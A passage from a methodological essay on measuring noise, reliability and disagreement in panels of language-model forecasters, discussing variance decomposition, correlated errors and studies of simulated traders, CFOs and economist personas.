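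Three models are too few to estimate the split for one question with any precision. In the example, sampling noise alone would produce averages this far apart only about 3% of the time, so the models probably do differ. But if the forecasts are roughly normal, the 90% interval around the estimated 56% share of noise runs from about 5% to 95%. Such estimates become useful only when averaged over many questions.

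Measuring the noise question by question is also better than comparing overall scores from repeated tests. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions and estimated the noise both ways. The estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions.

### Constant leans and disagreement about particular questions

With many questions, the variance between models can be split further into a constant lean and disagreement that depends on the question. One model may give probabilities 10 points higher than another on every question. Or the two may agree on average, but one may be 20 points higher on an election and 20 points lower on an inflation figure. A constant lean is unrelated to the content of any particular question, and recalibrating each model separately would remove most of it. Disagreement that appears only on certain questions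 is more interesting, because the models may be weighing the evidence differently.

Messing measured the sources of variation in ratings from three models that judged whether a chatbot's answers were safe. The models rated 141 answers, with several wordings of the instructions and repeated calls. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and disagreement about particular answers accounted for 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%, but another 12.4% came from wordings that affected some judges more than others. He suggests recalibrating or removing a judge that leans strongly one way, and examining more closely the answers on which the judges disagree.

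Repeated calls also contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in an average over 141 answers, but averaging cancels most of the noise. The noise in a single answer was large, and that is the noise that affects a panel's spread on one forecasting question.

The shares also depend on what the researchers measure. Haase and colleagues gave 12 models 10 versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle, and ran each combination of model and version 100 times.

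| Source of variance | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |

The same outputs gave very different splits for the two measures, so there is little reason to expect either split in forecasts.

Temperature can change the split as well. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found that differences between questions accounted for most of the variance at a temperature of 0.2 and noise between runs accounted for most of it at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. If a single model's answers each score 1 or 0 and the share of right answers is a, the total variance is a(1 − a), so a change in temperature that leaves accuracy the same can only move variance from one part to the other. Accuracy doesn't fix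 the total variance of stated probabilities in this way, so a higher temperature can increase it. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers.

### Dividing a fixed number of runs

The split helps to decide how many models to use and how often to run each. With M models and R runs of each, the variance of the panel's average is

(between + within/R) / M

The following results are for 15 forecasts, using the variances from the example and assuming that other models would differ from each other about as much as those three.

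| Design | Standard deviation of the panel's average |
|---|---|
| 1 model, 15 runs | 9.3 points |
| 3 models, 5 runs each | 5.8 points |
| 5 models, 3 runs each | 4.8 points |
| 15 models, 1 run each | 3.5 points |

More runs of one model can't reduce the 0.008 that comes from the choice of model. Running fifteen models once each gives the steadiest average, but then we can't tell how much of the spread is sampling noise. Running a few of the models twice on many questions would give a reasonable estimate of that noise with little extra computation.

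Messing found a similar pattern in the safety ratings. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many calls. Using five wordings and repeating every call eight times cut it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the original setup.

### How much noise forecasts contain

To measure the noise in forecasts, Fezzi gave four models the same prompt six times for each of 150 late-stage cancer trials, asking how likely the trial was to be completed. The median standard deviation was about 2 percentage points for every model, including Gemini 3.6 Flash at a temperature of zero.

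The median standard deviation badly understates the noise in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's forecasts. They were identical in all six runs for 43% of the trials, but for 21% they jumped between 0 and 100%. If the standard deviation were 50 points on a fifth of the questions and 2 points on the rest, the median would be 2 points, but the square root of the average variance would be 22. The law of total variance uses average variances, so an analyst who used the median would mistake most of DeepSeek's noise for stable disagreement.

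The other three models may also look steadier here than they would on questions that are still unresolved. The 150 trials had already ended, and the models remembered many of them. A model's forecasts should vary less when it remembers the outcome. From a description without the title or registry number, Claude Opus 5.5 could give the exact registry number for 69% of the full set of 675 trials.

Other forecasting systems vary more from run to run. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. Averaging ten independent runs removes 90% of the noise variance, so the improvement implies that single forecasts have a standard deviation of about 10.5 points across runs, part of which may come from differences in search results. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), one small model's forecasts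 differed by 6 points on average between two runs, even though each forecast was the median of five samples.

The GPT-5.1 experiment also shows that some errors remain after averaging. The probabilities of an event and of its negation should add up to 100%. The squared error in this sum fell by 76% when the researchers averaged ten runs, so most of it was noise. The probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes should also add up to 100%. Averaging reduced the squared error in that sum by only 21%, so the model must have been making much the same mistake in every run.

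### The spread is itself an estimate

A standard deviation calculated from a few agents is imprecise. For n independent, normally distributed forecasts, the sample variance has a relative standard error of √(2/(n − 1)). A small percentage change in a variance changes its square root by half as much, so the relative standard error of the standard deviation is about

1 / √(2(n − 1))

The last column of the table shows how much the measured spread would vary if the true spread were 10 points.

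| Agents | Relative standard error | Range of 95% of measured spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 3.5 to 16.7 points |
| 10 | 24% | 5.5 to 14.5 points |
| 30 | 13% | 7.4 to 12.6 points |

If five agents answer two questions with the same true spread, the measured spread on one question will be at least twice that on the other about one time in five, by chance. Ranking questions by the disagreement among five agents is therefore unreliable unless the true spreads differ greatly. Reducing the relative standard error of the measured spread to 10% takes 51 agents.

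These figures are optimistic for forecasts like DeepSeek's. If one run in twenty jumps to 0 or 100%, most panels of five will contain no such run, and the rest will have a very large spread.

They also apply only when the agents are a sample from a larger population, such as all the runs a model could produce. Ramdowar divides by seven instead of six when he calculates the spread of his seven frameworks, because he wants to describe only that panel. He warns that the result is not an estimate from seven independent draws.

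### The reliability of repeated panels

Repeating a panel and averaging the results reduces the noise. Reliability is the share of the remaining variance that comes from real differences. Suppose a measurement has a variance of "between" across the things it compares, and repeating it adds independent noise with a variance of "within". Averaging R repetitions divides the noise by R but leaves the real differences alone, so the reliability is

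G(R) = between / (between + within/R)

This is also the expected correlation between two independent sets of R-run averages. With the three models' variances of 0.008 and 0.010, G(1) is 0.44, G(5) is 0.80 and G(10) is 0.89. Reaching a reliability of at least 0.9 takes 12 runs of each model.

The formula works for a panel's spread as well as for its forecasts. Suppose a panel consists of five runs of one model, and the true spread averages 10 points but varies across questions with a standard deviation of 3. A single panel measures each spread with an error of about 3.5 points, so

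G(1) = 3² / (3² + 3.5²) ≈ 0.42

Averaging the spreads from five such panels raises the reliability, G, to about 0.79. Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker. If the true spread correlates at 0.5 with some exactly measured quantity, the measured spread will correlate with it at about 0.5 × √G, which is 0.33 for a single panel and 0.44 for five.

The correlation between two sets of forecasts gives a quick estimate of G(1). Fezzi collected forecasts for the cancer trials twice, about a week apart, and the correlation was 0.96 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.89 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for DeepSeek. By the formula, the average of four DeepSeek runs would be as repeatable as one run of GPT-5.5. The correlations slightly understate the repeatability of all three models, because the first collection accessed them by a different route and used a program that misread some of the answers. Gemini's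 correlation doesn't measure repeatability, because Google began serving a newer model under the same name between the two collections.

### An example with 6,075 survey responses

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, ran one of the largest tests of repeatability. They told GPT-5.4 to play the chief financial officer (CFO) of a particular company on a past date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They called the model three times for each of 6,075 survey responses that real CFOs had given between 2002 and 2025. The same statistics apply to these ratings as to probabilities of events.

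About 96% of the variance was between responses and 4% was between calls with the same prompt, so G(1) is 0.958. For the average of three calls, the formula gives about 0.985, which is the figure Graham and colleagues report.

The high figure partly reflects how much the prompts varied. They covered 93 quarters, good and bad, and hundreds of companies, and many included the CFO's own earlier ratings. In a more uniform group, the same amount of noise would be a larger share of the variance. The 4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for one call, or 1.9 for the average of three. In an average quarter, ratings from the simulated CFOs whose prompts included earlier ratings had a spread of roughly 15 points, so noise would account for less than 2% of their variance. Ratings from the other simulated CFOs had a spread of only about 4 points, so noise would account for about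 a fifth of the variance if their calls were equally noisy. A reliability figure therefore applies only to panels and questions similar to those used to calculate it.

### Repeatable disagreement can still be an artefact

High reliability shows that the panel would disagree in the same way again, but it doesn't show why the agents disagree. An agent told to be an optimist may forecast 80% every time, and one told to be a pessimist may forecast 20%. Reliability would then be perfect, even though the 60-point gap came entirely from the instructions.

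The simulated CFOs are a realistic example. Everyone in a given quarter rated the same economy. The model's spread was 90% as large as the real CFOs' spread when the prompt contained a person's earlier ratings, and 26% as large without them. Graham and colleagues instructed the model to treat the earlier ratings as strong evidence of the person's style and "optimism bias". Most of the stable disagreement therefore came from what they had put in the prompts about each person.

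This served their purpose, which was to predict what each CFO would say. On a fixed set of 3,594 responses, the full prompt explained 38% of the variation in the real answers, compared with 10% without the earlier ratings. But the spread mostly measures how different people use a 100-point scale, rather than uncertainty about the economy.

Smaller details of a prompt can have similar effects. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that cues about prestige shifted models' ratings by 12 to 13 points and changes in context shifted them by 69 to 85. These shifts were systematic, so repeating the prompt would not average them out.

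Using different models instead of different personas avoids artefacts of the personas but not of the models. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared how models from seven providers scored companies' earnings calls on thirteen measures. The researchers standardized each provider's scores, so the disagreement could not come from one provider's models scoring consistently higher than another's. If the models disagreed because a call was ambiguous, investors and analysts should also have disagreed more after it. But the models' disagreement was not significantly related to any of five later outcomes, including the spread of analysts' forecasts and trading volume. This is consistent with much of the disagreement coming from the models themselves, though analysts may have resolved the ambiguity with other information.

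A crossed design, in which every model answers with every persona and the same articles, can help to show whether the disagreement follows the model, the persona or a particular combination. The analyst can also give the agents different articles and then swap them. If an agent forecasts 70% with one set and 40% with another, and the other agents' forecasts depend on the articles in the same way, the disagreement comes from the articles. If each agent's forecast stays the same after the swap, the cause is more likely to be the prompt or the model.

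## Testing whether the spread tracks uncertainty

Stable disagreement can still come from the personas or from the models' tendencies, so a spread that measures uncertainty should also predict something outside the panel. Researchers don't agree on what epistemic uncertainty means, and what the spread should predict depends on the definition.

### Rival definitions of epistemic uncertainty

Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a learner that is estimating the probability of an event and has ruled out every value except 0 and 1. A panel of ten agents in the same position would have five forecasting 0% and five forecasting 100%. How much epistemic uncertainty the panel has depends on the definition.

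| Definition of epistemic uncertainty | The panel split between 0% and 100% |
|---|---|
| How much the plausible forecasts disagree | As high as possible |
| How many forecasts are still plausible | Close to zero, because only two remain |
| How far the question is from the training data | Unknown, because the forecasts don't reveal it |
| Total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part | Depends on the estimate of the aleatoric part |
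| Whatever uncertainty someone intends to reduce | Depends on whether anyone plans to look for more evidence |

The standard deviation fits the first definition. It is 50 points for the split panel and 29 points for a panel spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Under the second definition, the evenly spread panel ranks above the split one, because its forecasts don't rule out any part of the range.

The disagreement definition comes with a formula for splitting total uncertainty into two parts. Kirchhof and colleagues give a version based on entropy. With squared errors, which match the Brier score, the split for forecasts pᵢ with mean p̄ is

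p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the average is meant to represent the aleatoric part and the variance the epistemic part. If ten agents all give a coin a 50% chance of heads, the total is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. For the ten local election forecasts described earlier, which ranged from 10 to 90%, the total is also 0.25, but 0.06 of it is epistemic.

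This split assumes that the uncertainty in each agent's forecast comes only from chance, which is often false. Agents that know no Swahili would all give 50% to each of two possible meanings of "kichwa", and the formula would wrongly count their uncertainty as aleatoric.

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of many methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates detected inputs unlike the training data about as well as the epistemic ones did, though the epistemic ones should have been better at this.

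Uncertainty can switch between reducible and irreducible. A forecaster's doubt about an election is reducible while she can still search for news. Once she stops, the remaining doubt is irreducible until she thinks of another search. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the practical task and choosing an uncertainty measure that helps with it.

### What the spread should predict

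Someone deciding how far to trust a forecast wants to know how large its error is likely to be. A central bank about to publish a statement may want to know how much its readers will disagree. Someone who can postpone a decision wants to know how much the forecast would change with more research.

The spread might predict one of these and not the others. A calibrated forecast of a coin toss has the largest possible expected error, but people don't disagree about it and research can't improve it. The day before an inflation release, every agent might give a 50% chance that the figure will exceed 3%. The panel would then have no spread, but its forecast would move to 0 or 100% the next day.

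Revision after new evidence is the closest match to the idea of reducible uncertainty. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says p today and will say p′ after seeing more evidence. If both forecasts are calibrated, p′ must equal p on average. Today's expected Brier score is p(1 − p), and the later one is

average of p′(1 − p′) = p(1 − p) − variance of p′

The variance of the later forecast therefore equals the expected improvement in the Brier score. If the agents in a panel differ in the way that better-informed forecasts would differ, the squared spread estimates the value of further research. In the election example, research would improve the expected score from 0.25 to 0.19. The squared spread does not estimate that value if the agents differ because of sampling noise or their personas.

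### Predicting error without adding information

Most tests compare the spread with forecast error, and such a comparison can succeed even when the spread is pure noise. Suppose the forecasts on every question vary by the same amount in log-odds, with a standard deviation of s. A given change in log-odds moves a probability near 0 or 1 much less than one near 50%, so the spread in probabilities is about

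spread ≈ s · p(1 − p)

For a calibrated forecast, this is just the expected Brier score multiplied by s. The table shows this for s = 0.4.

| Mean forecast | Spread | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 points | 0.25 |
| 30% | 8.4 points | 0.21 |
| 10% | 3.6 points | 0.09 |
| 2% | 0.8 points | 0.02 |

Error would rise steadily with spread, even though the noise is the same on every question and the mean forecast alone would predict the error just as well. Some link of this kind is hard to avoid even without constant noise, because the standard deviation of the forecasts can't exceed √(p̄(1 − p̄)), where p̄ is their mean. That limit is 50 percentage points when the mean is 50% and 14 when it is 2%.

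One remedy is to compare questions with similar mean forecasts, such as those between 15% and 25%, and see whether the errors are larger where the spread is wider. Another is to subtract the expected error from the actual squared error and regress the remainder on the spread. For an outcome y of 0 or 1, the remainder simplifies to

(p̄ − y)² − p̄(1 − p̄) = (y − p̄)(1 − 2p̄)

This averages zero if events happen as often as the mean forecast implies, and it is positive on average if the forecasts are too extreme. At a given forecast level, a wide spread can therefore predict extra error only if it indicates that the forecasts are too extreme. If the mean forecast is calibrated at every level of spread, the spread predicts no extra error, even if it predicts very well how far research would move the forecast. Questions with a mean of exactly 50% contribute nothing, because their squared error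 is always 0.25.

A positive result would still justify moving forecasts with a wide spread closer to 50%. Suppose events forecast at 20% happen 20% of the time when the spread is narrow and 30% of the time when it is wide. The average remainder then differs by 0.06 between the two groups. An analyst would need about 300 questions in each group, all with forecasts near 20%, for a good chance of detecting this difference. Sampling noise in the mean also makes forecasts slightly too extreme, but with ten runs and a spread of 10 percentage points, it adds only 0.002 to the remainder.

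### Spread and error in practice

Dai and colleagues ranked their test questions by three measures of uncertainty and plotted the Brier score against each, smoothing over 300 questions at a time. The models' stated confidence had no clear relationship with error. The variance across repeated runs was more informative, but it was less good at distinguishing among the most uncertain questions. The third measure came from their calibrator, the small model that corrects finished forecasts. The variance of the distribution it produced tracked error consistently, much as the spread of human forecasts did.

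The paper's main text reports no control for forecast level, which could explain much of this pattern. The calibrator is especially exposed. Its output is built from beta distributions, and a beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean m has

variance = m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1)

If a calibrator used the same α + β for every question, its variance would still rise in proportion to the expected error, even though it would contain no information about which probabilities are uncertain. The real calibrator combines five beta distributions and was trained on the spread of human forecasts, so its variance may well contain some of this information, but the plot can't show how much. Comparing questions with similar corrected forecasts would settle this.

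Variance across runs may have given a weaker result partly because there were so few runs. Claude Sonnet 4 had only three, and a standard deviation estimated from three runs has a relative standard error of about 50%, so some questions would rank among the most uncertain by chance. More runs might improve the result even with the same model.

Training on human forecasts brought the calibrator's distributions closer to the human ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch, fell from 11.1 to 9.4 for Qwen3-32B but only from 9.0 to 8.8 for Claude. For the Polymarket questions, however, price changes stood in for human forecasts, so a good match there is closer to predicting how forecasts will be revised than to predicting disagreement among people.

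*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) did control for an obvious confound. It ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 factual questions that required combining information from several documents, which the agents could search for and read. When an agent followed at most two different sequences of actions in its ten runs on a question, it answered correctly 82 to 87% of the time, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, accuracy was 41 to 65%.

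Hard questions could cause both the varied behavior and the wrong answers. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The control may be somewhat too strict, because it measures difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models, including the one under test, but the link still clearly depends on the model.

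Agreement was still useful for deciding which answers to accept. When Mehta kept only answers on which three runs agreed, accuracy for three of the models rose from 74–82% to about 88%, but this left roughly 40 to 45% of the questions unanswered. Gemini hardly improved. Stated confidence was nearly useless for detecting errors, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55 on a smaller set of questions, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for consistency across runs.

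These results don't carry over directly to forecasts. On a factual question, the share of runs that give the same answer is a rough estimate of the probability that the answer is right, so it corresponds to the forecast probability and not to the spread among forecasts.

### Thirty simulated traders

The most encouraging evidence comes from financial markets. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (Collodel, 2026) tests whether disagreement among simulated traders predicts how much interest rates move after a European Central Bank press conference. For each of 293 conferences between June 1998 and March 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the transcript and invented 30 traders with different attitudes to risk, psychological biases and ways of interpreting the text. Each trader then forecast the three-month, two-year and ten-year interest rates in the swap market.

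Collodel measured the spread of the 30 forecasts, averaged it over ten repetitions and compared it with the gap between the highest and lowest market rate the next day. The rank correlation was 0.38 for the three-month rate, 0.53 for the two-year rate and 0.46 for the ten-year rate. The market data begin in 2005 for the three-month and two-year rates and in 2011 for the ten-year rate, so these figures cover fewer than 293 conferences. Simpler measures of the text, such as sentence complexity or the number of hedging words, had correlations of at most 0.23.

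The spread might only distinguish calm periods in the market from turbulent ones. To check this, Collodel also used the average daily range over the three days before each conference. This average alone explained 25% of the variation in the later range, and adding the simulated spread raised the figure to 38%. The spread therefore contained information that recent volatility did not. Some of that information could have come from Gemini's training data, which probably described the turmoil of 2008 and 2022.

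Ten conferences took place after the model's training data ended, so they are a cleaner test. The rank correlation for these was 0.43 over 30 observations, one for each of three maturities at each conference. But both the simulated spread and the market range tend to be larger for long maturities than for three months. A panel that gave the same spreads at every conference, small for the three-month rate and larger for the other two, could reach a correlation of about 0.8 in such a pooled sample. A correlation of 0.43 is therefore only weak evidence that the panel's spread tracked differences in uncertainty between the new conferences.

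In one of the ten cases, March 2026, rates moved far more than the panel's spread suggested, mainly because a conflict in the Middle East had suddenly escalated. This shows a limit of the method, which gives the simulated traders only the transcript.

A single panel's spread was also hard to repeat, with a reliability between 0.1 and 0.5, compared with about 0.75 for the average of ten panels. The ten-panel figure implies a reliability of about 0.23 for one panel, so someone who ran a single panel should expect its spread to have a correlation of about 0.3 with the two-year rate, instead of 0.53.

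The spread among thirty independent traders would have been much steadier, with a relative standard error of about 13%. Even if the true spreads varied by only 30% of their average from one conference to another, the spread from a single panel would have a reliability of about 0.84.

The shortfall probably arose because the model wrote the whole panel, a table of 30 traders, in a single response. It wrote each row with the earlier rows in view, so the spread across the entire table could be narrow in one run and wide in the next. Adding more rows doesn't average out this variation, but repeating the request does.

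Collodel also tested whether the model invents more varied traders after reading an ambiguous transcript. For 30 conferences, the model created the traders in one request, without seeing the transcript, and produced their forecasts in a second. The new spreads had rank correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.53 with the original ones for the three maturities, and the link with the market did not change significantly. But the sample was small, and the model still wrote all the forecasts together in the second request.

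Another experiment suggests that the spread was measuring the ambiguity of the transcript. A second model rewrote the prompt several times to make the spread match the market more closely. The best version included an instruction to Gemini that disagreement among the traders must reflect the transcript's ambiguity, and this raised the average correlation on a held-out set of conferences from 0.47 to 0.57. A later version with numerical targets for the spread lowered it to 0.37.

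Gemini may therefore have estimated how ambiguous the transcript was and expressed that estimate as a table of traders. The estimate can be useful even if the traders are fictional. A natural comparison would be to ask Gemini to rate the ambiguity directly, which would take far less text.

The size of the spread was less reliable than its ranking of the conferences, and on average it was larger than the market range. Including the ranges around the previous three conferences in the prompt cut the average error by 19% for the two-year rate and 41% for the ten-year rate, without a significant change in the ranking. A standard deviation of forecasts and a one-day price range are different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to be equal without such an adjustment.

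### Seven models and 1,946 earnings calls

By contrast, disagreement between models predicted none of five later outcomes in *Same Text, Different Numbers*. Seven models scored managers' answers to analysts in 1,946 earnings calls held by large American companies in 2024. Each model ran at a temperature of zero and gave each call one score per measure, such as sentiment, uncertainty, political risk or teamwork.

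The researchers averaged the models' disagreement over all thirteen measures and tested how it related to five outcomes: trading volume, the spread of analysts' forecasts, the error of the analysts' average forecast, the gap between buying and selling prices for the shares, and the variance of returns. The controls included the analysts' disagreement before the call, the size of the company and the earnings surprise. Three of the five relationships ran in the opposite direction from the one expected.

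The result for analysts' disagreement is precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. Judging from the published coefficient and its t-statistic, a rise of one standard deviation in the models' disagreement would go with an increase of less than 2% in the analysts' average disagreement. However, the test leaves out any lasting ambiguity about a company that had already made analysts disagree before the call.

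The models sometimes disagreed for reasons that wouldn't apply to analysts. In one call, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 because of this discussion, while Alibaba's Qwen mentioned the discussion but gave a score of zero. The models disagreed about what counts as political risk.

The models differed widely even on a counting task. One measure was the number of specific items, such as names, dates and sums of money, divided by the number of words. The models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true figure to more than twice it. Substituting the true counts raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47.

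The models' own confidence didn't help identify the dependable scores. When both models in a pair were at least as confident as usual, their average correlation fell slightly, from 0.52 to 0.48. Newer models agree more. For September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google, the correlation on the counting task was 0.61, up from 0.37 for their predecessors, and on a measure of management clarity it was 0.73, up from 0.68. Some of the spread in an older panel may therefore have been plain error.

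### Why the results differ

The two studies set obviously different tasks. Collodel's traders forecast interest rates, and the test used the movements of those same rates. The seven models only described a text, and their disagreement about how much teamwork a call reveals may have nothing to do with next quarter's earnings. *Same Text, Different Numbers* draws this distinction too, contrasting its design with studies that use model forecasts or personas to represent people's differing beliefs.

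The spread also had different sources. A single model can widen the spread across its table of traders when a transcript is ambiguous. Seven models that each give one score will disagree more about an ambiguous text only if they resolve the ambiguity differently. They also disagree about clear texts because they interpret terms such as "political risk" differently. Standardizing each model's scores removes a constant tendency to score high or low, but not these differences.

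Using several models can still help. Collodel repeated the simulation with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model's spread had a correlation of roughly 0.5 with the market range, and the average of the three models' spreads correlated with it more strongly than any single model's spread did. The gain came from measuring the spread within each model and then averaging, not from measuring how far apart the models' answers were. A forecaster with access to several models could record both.

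The periods studied may also help explain the contrast. The conferences in Collodel's study cover the financial crisis, years of interest rates near zero and the steep rate increases of 2022. Separating a crisis from a calm period is easier than ranking companies within one year. Both studies controlled for earlier conditions, so those controls probably don't explain the contrast.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive. A better comparison would apply both methods to the same texts. For example, seven models could forecast interest rates after each press conference, alongside Collodel's simulated traders.

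### Probability intervals and revisions

Another option is to ask the model how uncertain it is about the probability, which takes one run instead of a panel. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for a lower probability, the smallest plausible value, and an upper probability, the largest defensible one. The width of the range represents the uncertainty, so an answer of "between 20% and 45%" has a width of 25 percentage points. For a fair coin, the width should be close to zero because the probability is known to be 50%.

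Yang and colleagues also build intervals from the lowest and highest probabilities from several runs or models. This range grows with the number of agents. If forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected range is 23 points for five agents, 31 for ten and 41 for thirty. Ranges are therefore comparable only between panels of the same size, while a standard deviation doesn't grow this way.

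A word puzzle tested whether the interval width tracks the uncertainty that more knowledge could reduce, rather than irreducible noise. GPT-5 mini had to infer a rule for transforming words from examples. Randomly changing some letters to lowercase added noise, and giving more examples added knowledge. With 80 examples, more noise raised the model's ordinary stated uncertainty but left the interval width almost unchanged. When the noise was held constant and examples were added, the intervals narrowed as the prediction errors fell, but the ordinary stated uncertainty stayed high.

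This is how a measure of reducible uncertainty should behave, but the advantage was smaller on real questions. Yang and colleagues tested how well each measure identified wrong answers on a set of exam questions. For GPT-5, the AUC was 0.862 for the interval and 0.859 for ordinary stated confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.786 for the interval and 0.733 for stated confidence. The range over five runs did better than the interval for GPT-5 (0.880) and worse for Gemini (0.747).

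The outcome of a future event can't show directly whether an interval had the right width. A calibrated 50% has the same expected Brier score whether the interval around it is narrow or wide. Revisions offer a better test, for intervals and panels alike:

1. Collect forecasts from a panel using news up to a fixed date, and record their mean and spread. For an interval, record its midpoint and width.
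2. Repeat the forecasts twice, once with the same news and once with two more weeks of news.
3. Square the change in the mean in each case. Subtract the squared change without new evidence, which is due to sampling noise, from the squared change with it.
4. Among questions with similar original forecasts, check whether those with a wider spread changed more.

The last step has to compare forecasts with similar probabilities, because those near 0 or 1 usually have less room to move. If a calibrated forecaster gives a forecast of p, the variance of the revision can't exceed p(1 − p), so the forecast level is a confound here as well.

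There seems to be no published test of this kind on forecasts of real events, although it would require fairly few resources. Researchers wouldn't have to wait for the events to resolve, and a measured change in a forecast contains more information than a Yes or No outcome. If forecasts with a wide spread changed no more than the others, the spread would be a poor guide to which questions deserve more research.

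## When agents agree for the wrong reasons

Agents' forecasts may be close together because the agents are well informed or because they are all making the same mistake. Language-model agents can easily share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text, often get the same prompt and may read the same news. If ten agents forecast 70% because they relied on the same misleading article, running ten more that rely on it won't reveal the error.

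### What correlated errors do to a panel

Suppose each of n agents misses an event's true probability by an error with standard deviation σ, and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. If the errors average zero, the panel's average forecast has an error variance of

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore only as accurate as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

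effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the same adjustment as for test questions that share a cause. Ten agents with ρ = 0.8 are equivalent to 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent forecasters. However many agents the panel has, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ. The last two columns of the table assume that σ is 20 percentage points.

| Correlation | Effective number, 10 agents | Effective number, 100 agents | Typical spread among agents | Typical error of 10-agent average |
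|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 20 points | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 14 points | 15 points |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 9 points | 18 points |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 4 points | 20 points |

As the correlation rises, the spread shrinks and the average forecast becomes less accurate. Someone who took a small spread as a sign of accuracy would therefore place the most trust in the least accurate of these panels.

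Preference training seems to be one cause of correlated errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies to hardly more. The researchers also compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, before and after direct preference optimization. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

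The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so the training improved each agent while making extra agents less useful. The correlations may be lower on forecasts, since TruthfulQA's questions were chosen because many people get them wrong.

### A panel of 2,368 personas

In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tested whether personas make agents disagree. They prompted GPT-4o with 2,368 descriptions of economists and had each persona answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, from 2013 to 2025. Every prompt included the bank's latest press release and current economic data.

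The personas hardly disagreed. Their median interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the forecasts, was mostly under 0.001 percentage points, compared with 0.17 or more for the human forecasters. Rounding accounts for part of this agreement. The prompt asked for one decimal place, so an interquartile range of zero means that at least half the personas gave the same rounded number. The standard deviation is less sensitive to rounding, but in the cases below it was still five to seven times as large among the human forecasters. The errors are for each panel's median forecast in the rounds up to 2023.

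| Forecast | Spread, GPT-4o | Spread, humans | Error, GPT-4o | Error, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 0.04 | 0.26 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Growth, two years ahead | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment, next year | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The personas and the human panel were about equally accurate, so the personas' closer agreement did not reflect better knowledge. For next year's inflation, the personas' typical error was more than twenty times their spread, compared with four times for the human panel.

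But these are single best guesses, and forecasters can agree on a best guess even when all of them are very unsure of it. Forecasters in the survey also give probabilities. Asking the personas for these would test their uncertainty more directly, but Iadisernia and Camassa left that for future work.

A hundred runs without personas had nearly the same errors as the runs with them (p = 0.31). The personas may have agreed partly because the researchers kept only neutral descriptions and dropped anyone described as an optimist, a skeptic or a critic. The prompts apparently also included the human panel's earlier median forecasts, which would have given every persona the same starting point. Simulated CFOs disagreed almost as much as real ones when each prompt contained a different person's earlier ratings, so a model can produce varied answers if its prompts contain varied numbers.

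### Errors that share an outcome

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how correlated models' errors are by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models could not search or write out their reasoning. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome and found correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 between pairs of models. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the result. At the average correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

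The correlations don't support that conclusion, because both errors in each pair contain the same outcome. When an event happens, subtracting 1 makes both errors more negative, even if the forecasts have nothing in common. For forecasts with standard deviation s that are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, the errors correlate at

V / (V + s²), where V = r(1 − r)

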